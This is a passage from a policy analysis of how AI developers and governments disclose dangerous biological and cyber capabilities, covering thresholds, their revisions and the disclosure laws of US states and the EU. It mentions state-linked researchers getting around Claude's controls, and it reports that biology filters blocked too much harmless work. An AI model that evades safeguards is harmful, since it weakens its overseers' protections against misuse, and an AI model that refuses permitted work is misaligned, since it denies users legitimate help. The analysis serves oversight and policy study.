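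But HotHardware reports that the bottleneck soon moved from finding flaws to sorting through the findings and getting fixes out. If each of the 23,019 findings took one working day to check and repair, the work would occupy 100 people for a year. Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them and distributing the repaired software. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, defenders had the knowledge and a solution existed, but the solution was slow to spread.

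Anthropic published what the model could do straight away, and later how many flaws it had found. For disclosing the flaws themselves, it cites the software industry's convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update. This wait covers a dangerous period, because by the square-root pattern about a third of the first year's exploits would come within 45 days of disclosure.

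Anthropic could have given its partners the model without telling anyone else, and nobody has separated the effects of the announcement from the benefit of early access. The announcement probably made other companies take patching more seriously, but it also alerted hackers that models could now do this. The episode is better evidence for graded disclosure than for immediate publication.

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that his organisation anticipates a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year (republished in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*). Defenders may find it harder to recognise, because biological abilities are slower and more expensive to test than cyber abilities. They would also be able to do less with a head start. A biological counterpart to Project Glasswing might help vaccine designers and DNA suppliers, but it couldn't give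 them a list of weaknesses in the human body and a fix for each.

### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND's August 2026 report is the clearest recent example of defenders using a public account of barriers. RAND (2026) maps the actions that could lead to an AI-enabled biological attack and considers where safeguards would do the most good. It proposes nine safeguards, arguing that no single one is enough.

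The last column of the table, which is not from RAND, applies Swire's question to each group: does the safeguard still work if attackers know about it?

| What the safeguards do | Number | What happens if attackers know about them |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | They mostly still work, though attackers may look for a less careful supplier |
| Screen products and customers for biological precursors | 1 | The same |
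| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | They work better, because nobody is put off by a defence he hasn't heard of |
| Monitor the use of AI models, and share warning signs between companies and governments | 2 | They may put people off, but precise details show attackers what to avoid |

The three deterrent measures therefore work partly through publicity. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as deterrence too, although people usually think of it as a response to an outbreak. An attacker who expects doctors to contain an outbreak quickly, and investigators to trace it to him, has less reason to attack. A government can deter attackers this way only if it tells people about its defences, but it needn't publish their weak points.

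RAND also argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise, but that a well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers. Against these attackers, it puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught.

Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She would put the most sensitive biological data behind tiered access, similar to the Biosecurity Data Levels, though Axios points out that restrictions could slow research. RAND warns that some of its safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Under the break-even rule, delays that long make it better to give a general warning early and withhold the details until defenders can use them.

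### Who attempts biological misuse

AI companies can examine how people use their models, so they would be among the first to see signs that published thresholds and barriers were attracting attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

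The people in all five cases were working scientists. At least four of the projects were linked to a state through funding, a national programme or the institution involved. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could have led to vaccines or medicines. Claude's help ranged from clerical work to drafting a grant application in about an hour. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

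Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It considers its cases a sign that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work and will get around its controls to do so, but not evidence of an imminent threat.

These scientists differ greatly from the beginners in the Active Site trial, and most of them would learn nothing from a report on where beginners get stuck. But we can't conclude from this sample that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic searched among state institutions, and its records don't include people using another company's model or an open-weight one. Other kinds of attacker also use AI. Boko Haram militants used several companies' models for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to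 University of Cambridge research published in July and mentioned in The Irish Times.

Neither Anthropic's report nor the other work described in this section links any attempt at biological misuse to a published threshold or barrier. Several of the scientists, or the resellers who served them, clearly knew about Anthropic's safeguards, but they could have learned about them when their requests were refused. The closest thing to a documented link is still al-Zawahiri's 1999 memo, which concerned alarming public statements rather than test results.

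There is a little more evidence from computer crime, where at least some attackers read what defenders write. Anthropic reports that one extortion group appeared to collect the reports that security researchers submit to bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and to use them for reconnaissance on particular targets. Criminals also rush to exploit flaws after a patch is released but before everyone has installed it. Other kinds of attackers probably read defenders' work too, but hackers can act on what they read within hours, and they have far more published flaws to choose from.

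The lack of a documented link between publication and misuse is weak evidence that publication is safe, since hardly anyone has looked for one. A company's records show what people asked a model, but rarely why they became interested. A developer such as Anthropic could count suspicious biological requests before and after it announces that a model has crossed a threshold, but it would need a long record to learn much. If it normally found 35 new research efforts of this kind a month, chance alone would typically move the count by about six, so a 20% rise (seven more) in a single month would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

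## Do published thresholds keep their meaning?

An announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold helps outsiders only if they know what the threshold means, can compare it with other companies' thresholds, and can rely on the developer not to change it. The biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are vaguely worded and measure a model's help against different baselines, and Anthropic has rewritten its upper threshold twice since March 2025. So far, thresholds have been more useful for prompting precautions than for showing the public how dangerous a model is. Developers have often added safeguards when they thought a model might be near a threshold.

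### Three companies' wording

The table compares the three companies' biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quoted the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording in July 2026. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect the same month. Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its upper one CB-2.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What help counts | Compared with what |
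|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A "well-resourced team" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The tools available in 2021 |
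| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the work itself | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

None of the five thresholds specifies a test or score that would determine whether a model has crossed it. According to METR, xAI and Magic are unusual among developers in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

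The companies' lower thresholds look similar, and Anterola and colleagues think a common standard would be easiest to agree on at this level, but they warn that the companies agree only on the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker's training, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker's resources, so a rich amateur and a poor biologist fit different definitions. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much harm would follow, which its testers have to estimate because they can't observe it.

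How much a model appears to help can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some project with the tools of 2021, a 3% chance with today's free tools, and a 4% chance with a new model. The new model quadruples his chance compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by only a third compared with today's free tools.

### The core biosafety threshold

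In May 2025 the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which found slight variations on one threshold in the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model crosses this threshold if it can help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources can. The Forum treats a crossing mainly as a reason to assess the model further or add safeguards, because information alone doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or materials.

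The companies agree that they should worry about unskilled attackers but leave most of the rest open. They say the help that counts must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge how much help meets that description. Two developers could read the Active Site trial's estimate, a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, and honestly disagree about whether it was significant.

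Developers don't agree on a baseline either. If they compare each new model with whatever is already available, they may miss a gradual increase in risk. Five successive models that each raise a novice's chance of success by a third would multiply it by more than four, although none would look alarming alone. A fixed baseline year avoids this, but the Forum thinks it may become too inflexible as other sources of risk change.

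Among the companies' thresholds, only Amazon's and Meta's require the attacker to succeed reliably or consistently. No one knows which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the core threshold. The Forum recommends testing for help at every stage of a project, from the idea to deploying the weapon. According to Anterola and colleagues, most existing tests measure the early stages, where the obstacle is a lack of information, and the field has no agreed AI tests for the final stages. A developer may therefore have good evidence about its model's advice but very little about the rest of the project that the threshold covers.

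### The end of tests chosen in advance

Some early thresholds were more definite. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes one that Anthropic used for its Claude 3 models. It concerned a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. Anyone with the tasks could have checked the result. IAPS objected that such a score is hard to translate into a risk to society.

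Anthropic dropped pre-specified evaluations in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, according to the policy's changelog. Anterola and colleagues mistakenly treat their absence as new in the 2026 policy. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

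Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

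There is a good case for this flexibility. A threshold defined as beating expert virologists on a written test would probably have triggered a warning too early. Models met that standard in 2025 but gave beginners little measurable help in the Active Site trial.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot predict a verdict or easily check it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. It points to a reliance on labor-intensive evaluations, and the newest automated CB-2 test it found dated from May 2026. A developer can reduce this problem without freezing its tests by following the STREAM standard and deciding how to interpret each new test before running it.

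### What the companies have declared

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. The model's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind this decision. They could not rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help, though Anthropic did not claim that it definitely would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the safeguards, which include filters that check conversations in real time, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, manual vetting of users who want exemptions, and controls against theft of the model.

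OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 later that year. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold for biology, but treated it as High. OpenAI's framework requires such a model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and security controls during development. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google DeepMind's own threshold.

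Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced that novices could now make weapons. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, readers can infer from its announcement only that the developer put the chance at 20% or more. The rule is sensible for safety, but people who count such announcements as crossings will overestimate what models can do.

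OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to cyberattacks in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model it treated as High for cyber capability, a designation that brought the same safeguard requirements. In April, OpenAI had firmer evidence for GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a programme called Trusted Access.

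Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy had left that threshold undefined, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, through Project Glasswing. A reader who looked only at which model had crossed a threshold would therefore have picked the one that did worse on this test. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, under which a single complete attack within a fixed computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards. Both models would have met that standard.

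In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach its Critical level for cyber. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, rather than applying the level as a precaution. It limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

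Anthropic's statements about CB-1 have been less consistent. It said in July 2026 that it treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it has since given Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. But *Section 2*, online notes on the tests of Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as likely crossed.

Anthropic's October filing to list on the stock market uses stronger language. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by Russian state media, quotes the company as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. Companies have a legal reason to describe their risks fully when they sell shares, which may explain the difference. But none of these statements gives a date when Anthropic went from acting as a precaution to finding that its models had the capability, so people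 who predicted when it would cross CB-1 have no clear date to check their forecasts against.

Anthropic has also handled doubt differently at its upper threshold. Doubt about Opus 4 was enough to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. But in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while saying that this verdict was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader who assumed that Anthropic always resolves doubt in favour of caution would be too reassured by this verdict. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue more broadly that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they use inadequate benchmarks and put too much weight on tacit knowledge.

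### How the upper threshold changed

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The policy texts confirm this. The old phrase appears in version 3.0 and the new one in version 3.4, and the changelog dates the revision to version 3.3, on 26 May. The texts also show that this was the second rewrite of the threshold.

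| In force from | Who gets the help | What help counts | How bad the result could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" | "Substantially uplift" their work, for example by speeding it up or greatly reducing technical barriers | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
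| May 2026 | A "well-resourced team" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

In May, the threshold changed to require more help from the model but less damage. The new wording is also more precise. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the test is whether the model could replace a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people have.

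However, it leaves out some dangers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises it for considering only whether a model can replace experts and ignoring other ways a model could help. Suppose a state programme already employs one of the few specialists, and a model lets her work twice as fast. In 2025 that could have counted as speeding up an existing programme, but now it may not count because the model hasn't replaced anyone.

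The new threshold also includes the claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier". If that claim is wrong or becomes outdated, a model could greatly increase the danger without crossing the threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now says it can't unconditionally follow its own recommendations for the industry while competitors ignore them. Readers can therefore infer less about what Anthropic will do from a crossing in 2026 than they could have from one in 2023.

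Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has revised its wording. In May 2025 its biological threshold referred to help that substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event", but by September it referred to expected harm.

### Correcting a poor threshold or moving the line

Anthropic says the new wording better captures the threat it is worried about. It had signalled the change in April, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote. There, Anthropic said that the old wording, taken "at face value", already applied to "many models", but that a literal reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, so it expected to revise the language. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, likewise describes the revision in its *Provision record* as adding "greater operational specificity".

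A sceptic could use Anthropic's own statements to argue that published thresholds don't keep their meaning. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. Two months later it said that many models met the threshold if read literally. It changed the wording on 26 May and published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 two days later. In June it described Mythos 5 in terms close to the old wording, but didn't say that the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

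The timing of a revision doesn't show whether it is an honest correction or a self-serving one. Developers have little reason to examine a threshold closely until a model approaches it, so both kinds of revision would tend to come at about the same time.

The changes to the safeguards are more informative. Under both versions of the policy, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use when a model crosses CB-2. If it had moved the threshold to avoid that work, it would presumably have left the protections as they were. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* discusses sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, which is much closer to the CB-2 threat than to the threat from a novice. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests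 it blocked by about 85%, because it had stopped too much harmless work, but still barred dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic seems to have taken some precautions against expert attackers without declaring that a model had crossed CB-2, which supports its account.

Anthropic's revisions have gone in both directions. If a company were only correcting errors, some of its revisions should make its thresholds easier to cross, and Anthropic did add thresholds in 2024 and 2025. But in 2024 it also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate alone as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

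Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to classify a change. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it from slowing. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the model has not crossed the threshold under the revised wording. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which isn't happening in this example. That aim is reasonable, but the revision also makes a crossing less likely.

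Anthropic could fairly easily produce better evidence. For a year after a revision, it could publish its verdict on each new model under both the old and new wording. It could release dated drafts showing whether it chose the new wording before or after it had test results for the models. Outside experts who hadn't seen those results could say which version better describes the danger. If they preferred the new version and the drafts predated the results, the charge that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the results would be much weaker.

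For now, Anthropic appears to have improved a threshold that was too vague to use, but only after its models had arguably reached it. Outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the change. Whatever the motive, the change has the same effect on people who had relied on the old wording.

### What happens to the forecasts

Forecasters are among those people. Suppose that in March 2026 one forecaster gives a 60% chance that Anthropic will have a model over its novel-weapons threshold by the end of the year, and another gives 10%. Anthropic then develops a model that meets the threshold's February wording but not its May wording.

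A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the February wording (crossed) | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Judged by the company's announcement (not crossed) | 0.36 | 0.01 |

If the question depends on what the company announces, the revision gives the worse score to the forecaster who understood the technology better. After a few such questions, readers would start trusting the wrong forecaster.

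An experienced forecaster will learn to predict the revisions too. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of a model that meets the old wording, a 20% chance of one that meets the new wording, and a 50% chance that the company will switch to the new wording, she should put the chance of an announced crossing at 40% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%). But a government that reads her forecast can't separate what she expects of the model from what she expects the company to do with the wording.

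Researchers can also lose track of revisions. Anterola and colleagues quoted version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy in the comparison they published on 20 July, although Anthropic had already replaced that version twice. Their table therefore contains the novel-weapons threshold that Anthropic had abandoned in May.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and marks the changes in most of them, so people writing forecasting questions can quote the wording, give the version number and name who will decide the outcome. Questions about measured results are safer still, because their meaning doesn't change when a company rewrites its policy. An example is "Will at least 25% of beginners with AI complete the core tasks in a repeat of the Active Site trial by 2028?"

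## The laws and bodies that govern disclosure

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a large AI developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. These American laws mostly govern what companies tell the public, and they let companies withhold sensitive details from both the public and state officials. Under the European Union's rules, companies disclose nearly everything to officials but much less to the public. Government institutes and rival companies learn more through confidential agreements, which are voluntary.

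### The American state laws

The three state laws follow a template that began with California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework describing how they define capability thresholds and assess their models against them. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators.

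California lets companies set their own thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Each company decides which abilities could lead to such an incident, but must then comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. A vague threshold is also hard to enforce, because a court would have as much trouble as a forecaster deciding whether a model can "significantly help" somebody.

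A company may redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law gives no official a routine right to read that version, although the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

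The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could cover some of the help that matters most to beginners. A model might gather facts from 50 papers, explain them and diagnose a beginner's mistakes without revealing anything new. It is unclear whether the scattered papers count as a substantially similar form.

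The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very close to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But the wording differs a little. New York asks a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, while California asks only how it "approaches" them.

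New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting requirements, including making companies send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to demand unredacted copies, which would move New York closer to the European model, but the law does not require it to.

Illinois goes furthest of the three. Its law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also stops cities from making their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

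In Illinois, a large developer will have to hire an auditor each year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to work on company premises and take no notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the state relies on the auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, to check the redacted material.

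The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that covers frameworks. That part allows only necessary redactions and bans misleading statements, so an auditor could presumably object to a redaction that protects nothing. The auditor could also catch an error like the one METR found in Anthropic's account of its staff survey. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are any good, so a company with a useless threshold could pass if its records were perfect.

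New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the same amounts.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

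The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can sign the Code or show compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code, but the Code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

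A company that signs must send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must send its framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the day the model goes on the market. The company can redact the model report only where national security law requires it, so it can't withhold information from the AI Office to protect trade secrets or public safety.

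A signatory has to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the chapter's publication rule doesn't require it to explain what it removed.

In the framework, the company must also forecast, for each systemic risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions. Outside forecasters would find these estimates very useful because the company knows its own plans, but the rule on summaries doesn't guarantee that the public will see them. The AI Office could publish the median estimate and later report how accurate it was, although with so few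 companies it might have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | The same, except universities in the state doing academic research | The same as California | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
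| What the public gets | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | The unredacted framework and model report, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
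| Grounds for withholding from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Who checks the withheld part | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An auditor hired by the company | The AI Office |

### One test result in California and the EU

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial on a new model. Of 40 beginners who use the model, 12 complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with 4 of 40 without it. Nearly everyone who fails does so at the same stage. The company decides that the model has crossed its biological threshold, adds safeguards and releases it.

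In California, the company publishes a summary of its assessment and the result on or before the release date. It might say only that the model gave beginners significant help and that the company has added filters. It can't claim that the trial found no uplift, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it published the full trial report, it could black out the difficult stage on grounds of public safety, but it would have to describe the redaction. The law requires only summaries, so the company can avoid describing a redaction by leaving the stage out of its summary.

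California's officials would learn no more than the public. The trial result is not a "critical safety incident", which requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. Companies also send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these cover risks from the companies' own internal use of a model and don't have to cover what a customer could do with it.

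In the EU, the AI Office would receive an unredacted model report by the release date. It could also ask for a detailed description of the trial and its results, which could show where the beginners failed. The public might get a general statement about the risk and the safeguards.

This could let the AI Office check the company's explanation of the failures, but only if its staff can tell a lack of practical skill from bad advice. It also gives more people access to the sensitive detail.

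If the company kept the model for its own use, the public in the EU and California would not be entitled to the trial result. The EU's model report is due only when a model goes on the market. California's government would receive a summary of the risks from internal use, but probably not the result of a trial about what beginners could do. Releasing the model to a small group may still count as deployment in California, where the term includes letting a third party use a model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A programme like Project Glasswing, whose partners used the model to repair their own software, would therefore probably trigger a public report there.

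### Confidential channels

Government testers often see a model before the public does. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the US institute and the UK AI Security Institute published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

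The institutes decide case by case how much to publish. The British institute's results for a simulated 32-step attack let outsiders compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The American institute published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It needed no confidential agreement to do so because anyone could download the models. Outsiders know less about the American government's newer arrangements because the White House has kept its August 2026 testing framework confidential.

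Companies also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses in their models. If one company finds a way around its safeguards, the others can check whether the same method works on theirs. The Forum publishes general briefs, such as its reporting tiers, but not the warnings. This keeps the details from attackers, but a developer outside the group may not hear about a problem that also affects its model.

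The state laws require a few companies to report incidents. California will publish a report on these incidents each year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. All three states must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. Because so few companies have to report, even "one incident involving stolen model weights" might identify the company, so the states may publish very little. New York and Illinois can also include anything else they consider relevant to model safety, which would let them publish general lessons from the confidential summaries of internal risks.

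These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. New York appears to have intended the same, but its exemption cites the wrong section of its own law, so a journalist might try to obtain the summaries there.

The EU's definition of a reportable incident is broader than California's. A company that follows the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

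Employees can bring withheld information to the authorities. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The provision doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper, so it mainly helps officials, who can then question the company.

### Reporting before release

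Officials would have more time to prepare if they learned about a dangerous ability during training. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

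The EU has kept part of this approach. A company must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will reach the computing threshold, and a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks after giving notice. Signatories also run simple tests at set points during development, and their model reports describe how future models might differ from current ones. Officials still don't receive the full report until the model's release.

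Early reports would sometimes overstate the danger and sometimes understate it, since a half-trained model may improve a great deal before release. They would also reveal commercial plans. One compromise would be to require a report only when an early test result reaches a level the company chose in advance. This would warn officials without sending them every experiment, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could set the level very high.

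### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. These evaluators could find problems that no report mentions, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic ran without biological filters.

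Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its auditors may duplicate some of the work Illinois will require in 2028, but they could start sooner.

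The value of both commitments for disclosure depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say. An embedded evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, as METR did in its pilot with Anthropic, can improve the company's decisions, but readers will learn only what the company approves.

### Rules on biological research

American rules on dangerous biological research have mostly been conditions attached to grants. A policy published in May 2024 required institutions with federal funding to review certain work on dangerous pathogens and toxins before it began. If a project raised concerns, the institution had to plan how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results responsibly. The policy encouraged, but did not require, similar oversight of computer models that might help design dangerous pathogens. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, and a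 new policy followed in July 2026.

Rules tied to grants have little effect on an AI company that pays for its own tests. A rule based on a list of dangerous agents would probably not have covered the Active Site trial, which used harmless materials, even though the trial's results showed where beginners struggle. The same rule could cover a university laboratory because of the virus it handles, whatever AI model it was evaluating.

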